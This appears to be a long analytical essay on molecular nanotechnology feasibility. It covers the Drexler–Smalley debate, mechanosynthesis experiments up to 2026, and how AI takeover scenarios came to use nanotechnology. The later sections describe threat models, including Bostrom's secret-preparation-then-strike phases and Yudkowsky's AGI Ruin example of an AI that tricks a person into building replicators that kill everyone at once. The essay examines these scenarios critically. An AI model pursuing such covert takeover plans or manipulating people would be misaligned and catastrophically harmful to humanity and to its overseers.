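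Joy objected to the idea of a defensive "nanoshield". Freitas and Merkle responded to calls to give up the research altogether by arguing that attempts to block it would fail and would mainly slow down responsible groups working on defences.

The hardest case in Freitas's paper is a deliberate attack in which replicators multiply quietly before doing any damage. He argued that defenders have three advantages during the quiet phase: they can prepare in advance, they don't have to spend effort copying their own machines, and destroying a complex machine takes fewer resources than building one. Once the damage begins, only the preparation remains fully effective. To illustrate how much surveillance a defense might require, he imagined about 10^21 monitoring machines that would inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year, using roughly ten gigawatts of power.

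The later AI scenario follows the same sequence, but the heat limit offers little protection against it. Freitas calculated the heat from machines that turn most of the living world into copies of themselves. Machines that only had to reach people would need far less total mass and release far less heat. Detecting them early would then depend on direct sampling, which nobody can yet do on the scale he described.

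### Smalley's objection to molecular fingers

Freitas assumed that someone could eventually build a replicator, but Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, denied it. Smalley had won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon, and was a leading supporter of government funding for nanotechnology. *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, his September 2001 article in Scientific American, stated in its subtitle that Drexler's tiny robots would never arrive.

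Smalley argued that a chemical bond depends on the exact position and identity of all the atoms nearby, not just the two it joins. An arm that inserts one atom must therefore control the surrounding atoms too, and Smalley assumed that each of them would need its own arm. The arms are themselves made of atoms, so they would not all fit in the reaction region, which is about a nanometre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which the atom would bond to the tool carrying it, so the tool often could not release it in the right place. He considered both problems fundamental. Finney (2001), in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, posted long extracts from the article and remarked that it had little new for people who already knew Smalley's criticisms.

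The argument is weak because it assumes that every atom needs its own finger. Atoms in a molecule already hold one another in place, and a chemist can join two molecules without gripping each atom. Stickiness can make mechanosynthesis fail, but only when a group of atoms binds more tightly to the tool than to the product.

Drexler made the first of these points in an open letter posted in 2003 by the Foresight Institute, which he had co-founded. He wrote that he had always proposed to position reactive molecules, and had never proposed to manipulate individual atoms with sets of fingers. Enzymes (the proteins that speed up reactions in cells) and ribosomes build precise structures without such fingers. Drexler wrote again the same year to press for an answer.

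### Enzymes, water and dry chemistry

Smalley answered Drexler in December 2003, when the trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed Drexler's open letter and three further letters. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange.

In his first reply, Smalley argued that the problem with fingers applied to reactive molecules as well, because each one contains several atoms that could go astray. He agreed that an assembler could do precise chemistry if it used something like an enzyme or a ribosome instead. But he asked where the enzymes would come from, how the machine would choose the right one and how it would detect when one was damaged. Enzymes and ribosomes also work only in water, he wrote, so they cannot build anything that water would destroy. Living things do not make steel, copper, titanium or crystals of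 silicon. A machine that used biological tools would share the limits and weaknesses of life, while one that worked without water would need a vast area of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries".

His claim about water was too strong, since some enzymes work in organic solvents with very little water, but he had found a real gap in Drexler's answer. Ribosomes show that molecular machines can build other molecular machines, but they have flexible parts, work in liquid, and use a small set of ingredients that suit the process. Their existence therefore does not prove that a stiff arm in a vacuum can build diamond.

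Drexler replied that he was not proposing to use enzymes. His factories would contain no living cells or roaming replicators and would rely on mechanosynthesis, which he also called machine-phase chemistry. Holding two molecules in the right alignment would let them collide repeatedly at the best angle, and keeping other molecules away would prevent most unwanted reactions. He expected each step to be as reliable as the switching in a digital computer if the ingredients were well chosen. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would have to change the conditions or aim for a different product.

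He also pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes, some of them by depositing atoms from a vapour. This weakens Smalley's claim about chemistry without water. But these methods produce material in bulk, while an assembler would have to add each piece at a chosen spot. Drexler suggested starting with molecular machines that assemble themselves in solution. Engineers would use them to gain a little control over where reactions happen, then use that control to build better machines.

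Smalley still objected that pushing two molecules together causes a reaction, but usually not the one you want. As the molecules react, all their atoms have to move in a coordinated way, he wrote, and an arm that can only push, pull and turn does not control those movements. He believed the reactions that would work reliably might make up "a very, very short list". He thought a better tool would need many atoms arranged around the reaction to guide it, much as an enzyme does, and a liquid to work in. He also accused Drexler and his supporters of frightening children. Smalley had recently read 30 student essays on nanotechnology before a school visit, and nearly half the students assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible.

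Neither man answered the other completely. To justify his "never", Smalley had to show that every possible tool would fail, and he did not. Drexler did not produce a list of reactions long enough to build a whole assembler, let alone one that could copy itself. The length of Smalley's list is a question for calculation and experiment. A replicator needs a longer list than a single product does, because it has to make every kind of part it contains, including the tools that make the parts.

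Drexler's supporters thought he had won. KurzweilAI's *CRN analyzes Drexler-Smalley debate* (2003) reported that Chris Phoenix, director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, had concluded that Smalley failed to show why the technology could not work. The Foresight Institute emphasised Smalley's admission that an assembler could use something like enzymes for precise chemistry. The New Atlantis (2004) claimed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler since he first set out his ideas in detail. These verdicts are fair if they mean that nobody had proved molecular manufacturing impossible, but they are not evidence that it would work. The Center and the Foresight Institute were also both already committed to taking the technology seriously.

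### From accidents to weapons

By this time, concerns about the technology had begun to change. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology focused less on runaway accidents and more on deliberate weapons, which it suggested early on might include tiny devices for use against people.

Phoenix and Drexler made the fullest case against fears of accidental runaway replication in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (*Nanotechnology*, 2004). They argued that nanofactories could multiply without being able to move around, live on natural resources or change gradually through mutation, and that without these abilities they could not replicate out of control.

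They therefore thought that governments could ban anything resembling a dangerous replicator without giving up the benefits of molecular manufacturing. They expected ordinary weapons to be easier to build than replicators and to attract more investment, so they recommended treating the danger as a matter of military competition and arms control.

A factory that cannot replicate out of control could still be dangerous if somebody ordered it to make something harmful. A system that can build a very wide range of products might also be able to build parts for a replicator, in which case its safety would depend on who controls the designs. The 2004 article assumes that people will be in control and that laws can influence them. That assumption would not hold for a misaligned AI with access to a nanofactory.

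### The 2006 review and the 2008 survey

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review in both of his letters to *Chemical & Engineering News*. A US National Research Council committee assessed his ideas in 2006 as part of a review of the federal nanotechnology programme. It doubted his performance figures too much to accept them as a basis for engineering, but it recommended experiments, which it would have had no reason to do if it had accepted Smalley's "never". The committee was mainly concerned with manufacturing, so its doubts apply even more strongly to replicators that would have to find their own food and fuel outdoors.

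Two years later, researchers at the University of Oxford asked a group of people to estimate the danger. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the results of an informal survey that they circulated at a conference on such risks on 17 to 20 July. Participants gave their best guesses of the chance that various disasters would happen before 2100. The median answers for two of the causes were:

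| Cause of death | At least one million dead | At least one billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25 percent | 10 percent | 5 percent |
| Superintelligent AI | 10 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent |

The median estimate for extinction from all causes was 19 percent. The median for extinction through a nanotechnology accident was 0.5 percent, a tenth of the figure for nanotechnology weapons. This difference fits the shift in concern from accidents to deliberate attacks.

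The answers also suggest that participants thought nanotechnology weapons were more likely than AI to kill a million people, but that most such disasters would stop short of extinction. For AI, the median estimates for a billion deaths and for extinction were the same. This comparison is rough, because each median is the middle answer to one question, not the view of any single person.

The survey is weak evidence about the real probability. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are likely to take such catastrophes more seriously than most scientists do, and few of them could have been experts on every danger on the list. The programme included talks on molecular manufacturing by Phoenix and his colleague Mike Treder and on AI by Yudkowsky, who published a chapter on AI risk the same year, so participants could hear the case for concern from its main advocates. No laboratory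 had built anything close to a replicator when participants made their estimates. The survey treated nanotechnology and AI as separate causes of death and gives no figure for a superintelligence that uses nanotechnology as its weapon.

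## 2003 to 2026: what laboratories have managed to build

To answer Smalley's objections, advocates of molecular manufacturing had to find reactions that a machine could carry out reliably by pressing molecules together, and then make one happen in a laboratory. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle had begun working on this informally in the autumn of 2000, when both were at Zyvex. Their effort grew into the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose network of researchers. By 2010 it had 25 participants at 13 institutions in the United States, Britain, Russia and Belgium, according to its *What is a Nanofactory?*.

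### A nanofactory by 2030

The Collaboration wanted to build a desktop machine that would turn simple hydrocarbons, such as natural gas or propane, into diamondoid products. The plan had four stages:

1. Show that a tool can build with diamond by mechanical force.
2. Assemble complex structures in this way under programmed control.
3. Run vast numbers of assembly lines at the same time.
4. Build a nanofactory that can make many products, including another nanofactory.

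In *“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal reports that the Collaboration expected to finish the plan's first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories working by 2030. It did not finish the first three stages on time.

Lack of money explains part of the delay. The Nanofactory Collaboration based its projection on ideal funding of $1 million to $5 million a year. Participants gave time and equipment worth about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010. The missed dates are therefore only weak evidence that the plan was impossible.

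Nearly all of the Collaboration's output was calculation. titotal found about a dozen peer-reviewed articles and some book chapters and patent applications, but could not identify any experimental results among them. The largest project took three years and ended in September 2007. It covered 65 reaction sequences and nine tool tips for making diamond, graphene and the tools themselves, including the steps for reloading each tool. The team also calculated which unwanted reactions might occur.

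This was a direct reply to Smalley, who had predicted "a very, very short list" of reactions that would work reliably. Its list of reactions was long enough, on paper, for the tools to make more tools, which a replicator would have to do, but nobody had carried out any of them.

### Placing two carbon atoms in a simulation

In one of its earlier papers, the Collaboration simulated a single operation, in which a tool carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface, sets them down and withdraws. The withdrawal is the difficult part, because the pair's bonds to the tool have to break while its new bonds to the surface hold.

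The tool in the simulation was a small cage of carbon atoms with germanium or silicon atoms at two of its corners. The carbon pair was attached to these corners, because the designers hoped it would come away from them more easily. titotal goes through the results in electronvolts, a unit of energy suited to single molecules. (Breaking an ordinary bond between two carbon atoms takes about 3.6 electronvolts.)

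When the tool lowers the carbon pair onto the diamond, the energy falls by about 3 electronvolts, so the new bonds form readily. Withdrawing the tool and leaving the pair behind takes about 5 electronvolts. That is roughly 200 times the typical energy of thermal motion at room temperature, so thermal motion would never shake the tool loose, but a mechanical pull could supply the energy. However, pulling the pair back off the diamond takes less energy than leaving it there, which is Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem.

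The researchers then simulated how the atoms would move during the pull. The operation failed in four of five runs with the germanium tool and in every run with the silicon tool. They considered the germanium result good enough to demonstrate the principle but not for manufacturing.

A later simulation, from 2006, used more than 100,000 hours of processor time and gave much more favourable results. According to the Foresight Institute's *diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200 atom surface*, the germanium tool placed the carbon pair both at room temperature and at about −193°C. titotal thought it unlikely that the atoms would end up in the higher-energy arrangement every time, but did not claim to know enough about simulated pulling to reject the result.

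The doubt is reasonable but not decisive. The outcome of a break under tension depends on which bond breaks first, and that can't be determined from the energies before and after the break. Still, when switching to a better model changes the predicted result from frequent failure to consistent success, it is sensible to wait for an experiment.

The earlier paper also found a problem that would get worse with more tools. Two loaded tools that met face to face would tend to fuse into one useless object. A loaded tool could also pull a hydrogen atom off its neighbour, and the hydrogen would cap the carbon pair and stop it from reacting. A single tool working in a vacuum can avoid both problems. A factory would have to keep millions of tools apart, and a replicator in the open would also have to protect its tools from air and water.

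### Ten months on diamond

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the project's only experimental team, but he had started as a critic. In a 2004 debate with a supporter of Drexler's ideas, he called even the most basic of these reactions "practically near-impossible". He asked how anyone would line up one tool with another, and said he had lost count of the experiments ruined when a molecule stuck to the tip of his microscope. The Nanofactory Collaboration wrote on its website that it wanted constructive scepticism from the technical community. Moriarty approved of its research despite his doubts, and eventually joined. The experiments began in October 2008 with about $3 million in funding.

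His team used an atomic force microscope, which moves a very sharp tip over a surface and measures the forces on the tip. The team could tell whether an operation had worked only from images that showed individual atoms. Moriarty told titotal by email in 2023 that ten months of work on diamond had produced only a few poorly resolved images.

One difficulty was that the tip often lost its shape. On silicon, the researchers could usually restore it on the spot. Diamond was too hard for this, so they had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces also took far more work to prepare than silicon ones. Simulations omit these problems because they start with a perfect tip and a clean surface.

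Moriarty had sounded more hopeful at the time. In an interview in the Foresight Institute's *mechanical manipulation of silicon dimers on a silicon surface video*, he said his team had very recently seen individual atoms on a diamond surface, though he expected them to be much harder to move than atoms on silicon. The two accounts are compatible if the team got sharp images occasionally, but not often enough to work with.

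After about a year, the team moved to silicon and made better progress. It used the tip to push pairs of silicon atoms on the surface from one position to another, making a tiny mechanical switch. Moriarty had said in the interview that success would prove key aspects of Drexler's proposal, namely using mechanical force alone to do chemistry on single atoms. The switch supported that idea, but it was not yet construction, because the atoms stayed attached to the surface throughout and the team did not add any new ones.

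titotal also asked Moriarty whether Yudkowsky's scenario was plausible. "We are a long, long, loooong way from the scenario Yudkowsky describes," he replied. He pointed out that researchers had written the letters IBM in xenon atoms 33 years earlier, and that nobody had since used a scanning probe to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure. Researchers mostly pushed, pulled or slid atoms across a surface. Picking an atom up and putting it down again, over and over, was a much harder problem.

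titotal described research on diamond mechanosynthesis as "fairly dead" and guessed that molecular nanotechnology was at least 60 years away at the current rate of progress, if it ever came.

### Carbon on silicon

The research had continued inside a company. Damian Allis, a chemist there, gives its history in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, on his blog Somewhereville. He joined Nanofactory Corporation in 2008, alongside two leading advocates of diamondoid nanotechnology. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought the firm in 2017 and turned it into CBN Nano Technologies. For years the researchers filed patents instead of submitting papers. A granted Canadian patent, *Improved Systems and Methods for Mechanosynthesis*, lists Freitas and Merkle among the inventors and CBN Nano Technologies as the owner. The company's first experimental preprint came out in August 2025, as Allis announced in Somewhereville's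 *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025).

Anyone who judged the field by its journal articles in 2023 was therefore missing its best-funded experiments. This is a reason to be cautious about any estimate of how far away the technology is, even one from a sceptic who knows the published work well.

The company uses a scanning tunnelling microscope, which detects the small electric current that flows between a sharp tip and a surface when they almost touch. Ordinarily, nobody knows exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, which makes controlled chemistry difficult. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) describe a way round this. They scatter tall, rigid molecules over a silicon surface and move a second piece of silicon, with a flat end, above them. Each standing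 molecule serves as a tip of known shape, which can both image the building site on the flat end and react with it. After a reaction, the researchers bring the same site to a fresh molecule.

The researchers first used this method to remove single hydrogen atoms from chosen places. It worked in 27 of 28 trials. The voltage was zero in these trials, so mechanical positioning drove the reaction.

Adding atoms came next. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the molecules to deliver carbon pairs. They placed nine pairs in the shape of an X, 18 atoms in all, and also extended some pairs into chains of four carbon atoms. The structures lasted for days or weeks under the microscope. One series of four operations built two four-atom chains side by side:

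| Operation | Successful attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93 percent |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97 percent |
| Extend one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92 percent |
| Extend the other pair to four atoms | 27 of 32 | 84 percent |

The same operation had caused much trouble in the early simulation, though the experiment used an easier surface and a different tool. By the team's calculations, the carbon's bond to the tool was about as strong as its bond to the silicon, and if anything slightly stronger. Those figures alone would suggest that the carbon should often come away with the tool, but it nearly always stayed on the silicon. The "sticky fingers" objection therefore fails for this reaction. The result also weakens titotal's reason for doubting the 2006 simulation, since that reason too rested on a comparison of energies.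 It does not confirm the simulation, because the experiment did not use diamond.

In another preprint, published in June, the company's researchers added carbon to bare silicon and removed silicon atoms from it. In a July preprint, they made carbon pairs on silicon by a different method, which helps to confirm what the microscope images show. Somewhereville claims that the company has now resolved a debate over feasibility that lasted more than three decades.

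That claim goes too far. The results show that mechanical force can put carbon in a chosen place, which supports Drexler on an important point, and titotal's verdict that the field was nearly dead is now out of date. But the results come from preprints by a single company with a commercial interest in the technology, so independent replication would add a lot. The debate was also about whether machines could build other machines, and nobody has yet made a moving part this way. Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) called the work another step towards advanced nanotechnology, but not yet a molecular assembler. Even Brian Wang, an early investor, concedes in *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers* that the company has shown less on diamond surfaces and on getting several tools to work together.

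### From 18 atoms to 70 million

The error rate is one measure of how far laboratories are from building a replicator. Multiplying the four success rates in the table gives about a 70 percent chance of completing all four operations without a mistake. If each operation succeeded 93 percent of the time, the chance of completing 100 in a row would be less than one in a thousand.

Freitas's smallest replicator would have about 70 million atoms, so placing them in pairs would take 35 million operations. For even a third of the copies to be perfect, no more than about one operation in 35 million could fail. The lowest failure rate in the table is about one in 36, roughly a million times higher. A machine that detected and corrected its mistakes could tolerate a much higher failure rate, and the researchers do check the site after every attempt. But checking takes time, and a replicator would have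 to do it without a laboratory.

The laboratory work is also much slower than Drexler's proposed assembler arm. The four operations in the table were attempted 351 times in total. At a million operations a second, Drexler's arm would make that many attempts in about a third of a millisecond. Cowie and colleagues bring the building site and the tool together in small steps and take a new image after each step.

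The experiments also run at 4 degrees above absolute zero. By the classical formula for thermal motion, a tool wanders almost nine times less at that temperature than at room temperature, which improves its aim as much as making it 75 times stiffer. A replicator drifting through the air could not rely on cooling and would need stiffer tools instead.

The largest gap between this process and a replicator is that the process does not make its own equipment. Chemists synthesise the molecular tools in advance, and each delivers one carbon pair before the researchers move on to the next. The microscope that positions the tools is an ordinary large machine. A replicator would have to make and reload its own tools and build everything that powers and controls them. The Collaboration's 65 calculated reaction sequences cover the tools, but laboratories have tested very few reactions of this kind.

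Researchers have not settled on a design for the rest, either. In September 2023, participants at a workshop in San Francisco were still comparing several proposals for the overall system, according to the Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023). One was a "molecular printer" that would assemble ready-made molecular blocks. This would be simpler than placing atoms, but someone else would have to supply the blocks.

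### Molecular machines made in solution

Most researchers who build molecular machines use ordinary chemistry, which makes enormous numbers of identical molecules at once, rather than a microscope tip. The 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to three pioneers of this work, which had produced molecular lifts, muscles and axles. Other researchers have made "nanocars", single molecules with four wheels. In races, microscope tips drive them electrically at up to 300 nanometres an hour, and titotal calculates that one would take about eight years to cross a finger.

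In a result that looks more like assembly, a British team built a molecular arm that picks up a smaller molecule at one place, swings round and releases it at another. The researchers control each movement by changing the surrounding solution, for example its acidity, so all the arms in the flask move together and none can be controlled separately. Each arm moves its cargo only between two fixed points. It can't make any part of itself, so it is a very long way from a replicator.

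Progress since then has mostly been in making such machines run more independently or do useful work. *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), an unsigned online digest, mentions a motor from November 2025 that directs the synthesis of rotaxanes (molecular rings threaded on an axle). It reports few new results on small molecular machines in the first half of 2026. A motor that helps to make another molecule is a small step towards manufacturing, but chemists still have to make the motor and supply the ingredients.

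Commercial descriptions can make the field sound more advanced than it is. In October 2026 the startup Atomic Machines announced that it had raised $250 million for a system it calls the Matter Compiler, and its founder compared the approach to a ribosome. The Vanguard USA's *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a fast relay* reports that the devices have features down to a few microns, or thousands of atoms across. The first product is a power switch for data centres. The performance figures come from the company, and even if they are accurate, the system does not place individual atoms.

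The word "nanorobot" can also mislead, because researchers often use it for small particles moved by a magnetic field, a chemical fuel or light. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Technology roadmap of micro/nanorobots*, review rapid progress on such devices for medicine and environmental work, but say their practical use "remains limited".

### DNA and artificial ribosomes

DNA is easier to design with than most molecules because its strands pair up according to simple rules. In DNA origami, researchers choose short strands that fold a long one into a planned shape. They have made spheres, cubes and flasks this way, and titotal describes one team's DNA nanorobot that targeted tumours in mice. More recently, researchers have built arrays of DNA robots that can change their arrangement, work that *MNT Weekly Delta* dates to November 2025.

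These structures come closer to copying themselves than anything made with a microscope tip. In 2017, researchers at New York University reported small rafts of folded DNA that replicated a pattern. Linked pairs of rafts acted as templates for joining new pairs, so the number of pairs could grow exponentially. But the researchers supplied finished rafts, and had to heat, cool and illuminate the mixture in every cycle. The process copied the way the rafts were joined, while laboratory equipment and living cells made the DNA. A general-purpose replicator would also have to make its own components and find its own materials and energy.

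Artificial ribosomes are a different approach that matters for the scenario because a programmable builder of molecules could in principle make parts for a better builder. In 2013, David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester announced a simple version. A molecular ring travels along an axle that carries three amino acids, removes them in order and joins them to a growing chain. About a billion billion of these machines together made a few milligrams of product. Unlike a natural ribosome, which can take new instructions each time, each machine works only once, and chemists fix the sequence when they build the axle.

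Other researchers start with the natural ribosome and alter it. In 2015, a team in Illinois joined its two main parts, which normally separate after making each protein, and showed that bacteria could survive using the modified version. This makes it easier to redesign the ribosome without disrupting the cell's normal protein production. The modified ribosome is much more capable than Leigh's machine, but it still makes only chains of amino acids and depends on the cell for energy, raw materials and instructions. The engineers also relied on the cell's evolved ability to copy itself, which they would otherwise have had to invent.

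## 1999 to 2022: how artificial intelligence entered the scenario

In an essay last revised in 1999, when he was about twenty, Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Ben Garfinkel, 2022) quotes his reasons: microscopes could already position single atoms and had recently formed bonds between them, and Drexler's own estimate was by then about 2013. Yudkowsky also wrote that 100 kilobytes of information from the future could specify a protein that would lead to nanotechnology overnight. On this view, the main thing missing was knowledge, which a superintelligence supplies in his later versions of the story.

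In 1999, Yudkowsky still saw people as the source of the danger. He expected human engineers to develop nanotechnology and thought that deliberate misuse was a "virtual certainty". He hoped that superintelligence would arrive first.

### An AI to guard against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set out how to win this race. He estimated when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others came first. He gave even odds of nanotechnology by 2010, or perhaps earlier, and expected AI in 2020. Nanotechnology would therefore arrive about ten years before AI unless somebody sped AI up, so he proposed building a self-improving AI between 2005 and 2010. If nanotechnology came first, he expected nuclear war or a war with nanotechnological weapons, which he thought much likelier and deadlier than a grey goo accident. The first priority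 would then be to keep some people alive, probably on a space station.

If AI came before nanotechnology, it would build the nanotechnology itself. Yudkowsky guessed this would take a couple of days in a laboratory its makers had set up in advance, though he said he was no expert and could be "totally off base". The machines would then go out into the world and "quietly reproduce", probably for a few hours. Once there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots, the AI could safely reveal itself.

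This sequence is very close to the extinction scenario. Yudkowsky presented it as a plan for protecting humanity, and only the AI's goals had to change for it to become a plan for extinction. The technical assumptions hardly changed, and in 2000 they rested on Drexler's theory and Yudkowsky's guesses about what a superintelligence could do with it.

Garfinkel believes fear of nanotechnology was a substantial part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded. Neither technology arrived by 2010. Around that time, Philip Moriarty's team was pushing pairs of silicon atoms back and forth with a microscope tip. Garfinkel uses this episode and others to argue that people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He concedes that he picked the examples to make a point and that it may be unfair to bring up something Yudkowsky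 wrote at twenty.

The missed date is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. But it is relevant to the idea that laboratories lacked only a small amount of information, because Yudkowsky kept that idea when he changed his mind about AI.

### A week from protein folding to nanotechnology

Yudkowsky later disavowed everything he had written before 2003. According to Garfinkel's summary, the main mistake Yudkowsky admitted was planning to build an AI without accounting for how difficult and important it would be to align it. A misaligned AI with nanotechnology would be a threat instead of a guardian.

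His chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* takes this view. It came out in 2008 in a book on global catastrophic risks, but Yudkowsky (2006) had completed a draft by 31 August 2006. The chapter considers an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person and so would have more than 19,000 years to think in a week. People would seem almost motionless to it, so it would want tools that worked at its own speed. One of Drexler's proposed arms, at a million operations a second, would complete about one operation per second of the AI's experience.

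To get such tools, the AI first learns to predict how proteins fold. It then obtains a very primitive molecular machine, uses that to make a better one, and continues until it has molecular manufacturing. Yudkowsky imagined that this might take about a week after the AI could solve the folding problem. He stressed that the scenario was only his own idea, and that an AI with thousands of years to think might find a better way.

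Faster thinking would not speed up chemical reactions or human helpers, so the AI would spend most of the week waiting. The estimate also leaves little room for failure. If a machine did not work, the AI might find the cause almost instantly from its data, but it would have to wait again for the next attempt.

Yudkowsky made a far larger claim in a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. According to Garfinkel, he suggested that an AI with nanotechnology could plausibly increase economic output by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. That is about 66 doublings, which would take a little under eight days at the 10,000 seconds per doubling that Drexler proposed in *Nanosystems*. The claim therefore amounts to running Drexler's factories at full speed without interruption. Lack of energy would stop them long before that, because the world uses about 20 trillion watts, and 10^20 times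 as much would be the output of roughly five million Suns. However, an AI would need only a tiny fraction of this growth to overpower humanity.

He also imagined that a small team with little computing power would build the AI in a basement, and that it would rapidly become more capable before the world noticed. Garfinkel points out that progress has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data. Secrecy is therefore harder to assume, because governments and rival companies can see a large data centre and may have advanced AI systems of their own.

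### Bostrom's surprise attack

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-edited the 2008 book, brought these ideas to a much larger audience with *Superintelligence* (2014). Garfinkel describes its case for AI risk as a somewhat fleshed-out and adjusted version of Yudkowsky's.

In Bostrom's four-phase account of an AI takeover, researchers build an early AI, the AI improves itself until it is superintelligent, it prepares in secret, and then it acts in the open. The open phase might begin with a strike to eliminate humanity. In his illustration, replicators spread around the world during the secret phase, then all produce weapons at a set time. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter had explained how an AI might gain power through nanotechnology. Bostrom added a detailed account of how it might use that power to kill everyone at once, though he expected that a superintelligence could think of something more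 effective.

He also described how humanity could die out without an attack. An AI certain it could not lose might ignore people and start building on a global scale, and people would die as its factories destroyed their habitat.

A surprise attack requires the machines to stay hidden until they have reached practically everyone. Destroying the habitat requires no secrecy, but people would see it coming and fight back, so the AI would have to be strong enough to win an open conflict. Showing that replicators would be easy to detect therefore rebuts only the surprise attack.

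### The passage in *AGI Ruin*

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. In the second item, he claims that a sufficiently capable AI with some way of influencing the world "will not find it difficult" to gain overwhelming power without relying on human infrastructure. His usual example is nanotechnology.

In this example, an AI that can only communicate persuades somebody who does not know they are dealing with an AI to help make a molecular machine. That machine builds better ones, which build microscopic replicators that run on sunlight. The replicators spread around the planet, enter people's bodies and strike at a set time. Yudkowsky did not explain how they would kill. He wrote that losing a conflict with such an AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead "within the same second".

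The example supports Yudkowsky's argument that denying a dangerous AI robots and factories would not make it safe. If messages are enough to get the first machine built, the only safe AI is one that has no goals that would lead it to build one. If the attack leaves no survivors, nobody can learn from the mistake, which is why he insisted that alignment has to work on the "first critical try".

Today's AI systems run on chips and electricity that people supply, so an AI that killed everyone would soon shut down unless it had something else to do their work. In the example, nanotechnology both kills people and replaces them. A weapon that could only kill would not be a full substitute, because the AI would have to keep people alive until it had enough robots to do without them.

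Yudkowsky also gave nanotechnology a protective role, much as he had in 2000. He argued that whoever first aligns a powerful AI would have to use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example was using nanomachines to find and destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI systems. He did not recommend this, and said it mildly overestimated the power needed. His argument therefore relies on nanotechnology both as an example of what a misaligned AI could do and as a measure of how capable an aligned one would have to be.

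He argued that an AI could do all this with so few experiments because a superintelligence would learn from much less evidence than people need. A yes-or-no result can at best rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so twenty perfectly chosen results could pick out one design from about a million (2^20). That is the minimum, and an actual project might need far more results because real experiments are seldom so informative. The right design also has to be among the candidates to begin with.

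Another item on his list makes the same difficulty clearer. It would be impractical to train an AI through a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology, he wrote, so an AI able to build it would have to apply what it had learned elsewhere to a very different problem. He used this to argue that alignment would also have to carry over to unfamiliar situations. But it applies to the AI's engineering as well, because the AI would have had no practice at making molecular machines when it built its first one.

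### How much the lower-bound argument proves

Yudkowsky called the example his "lower-bound model" of how a powerful intelligence would kill everyone. He was not predicting that an AI would choose this method. If p(s) is the probability that a plan s succeeds, an AI that can recognise its best plan has a chance of success of at least

max p(s) ≥ p(nanotechnology plan).

This inequality is true, but its usefulness depends on the nanotechnology plan's chance of success. If that chance is 80 percent, the AI's best plan has at least an 80 percent chance. If the nanotechnology plan cannot work, the lower bound is zero. A critic who refutes the plan therefore removes Yudkowsky's lower bound without setting an upper one. The AI might still have a better plan, but that claim would need a separate argument.

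Yudkowsky was confident because there had been "pretty detailed analysis" of what nanotechnology could do, which he thought was "sufficient to carry the point". The most detailed analysis is Drexler's, but it sets a lower bound only on what finished machines could do, not on the chance that an AI with only a communication channel could get the first one made. *AGI Ruin* does little to establish that chance, and most of the serious replies since 2022 have been about it.

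Defenders sometimes treat the example as if its failure would not matter at all. That can't be quite right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you are 80 percent confident that a superintelligence could gain overwhelming power by some method of this kind. If you are wrong, the nanotechnology plan is certain to fail. If you are right, suppose that it still has a 50 percent chance of failing, because the AI might have to use a different method. On learning that the plan fails, your confidence should fall to

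(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 67 percent.

If you had always thought the example was a rough sketch with a 90 percent chance of failing, its failure would lower your confidence only to about 78 percent. The failure should therefore matter most to people who found the example convincing.

### What AlphaFold settled

In the same passage, Yudkowsky recalled that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized supercomputers. He said people raised this objection less often after AlphaFold 2, an AI system from DeepMind.

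The objection had seemed reasonable because a chain of 100 amino acids would have about 5 × 10^47 possible shapes even if each amino acid could take just three positions. A computer that checked a billion billion shapes a second would need more than 10^22 years to try them all. AlphaFold 2 avoids this search. DeepMind trained it on the many protein structures that scientists had already worked out in laboratories. It also compares a protein with related ones in other species, because two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein. In a blind test in 2020, many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

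Yudkowsky was right about this and the critics were badly wrong, since the task did not even require a general AI. That is a good reason to distrust claims that a scientific problem is too hard for a superintelligence because the number of possibilities is enormous.

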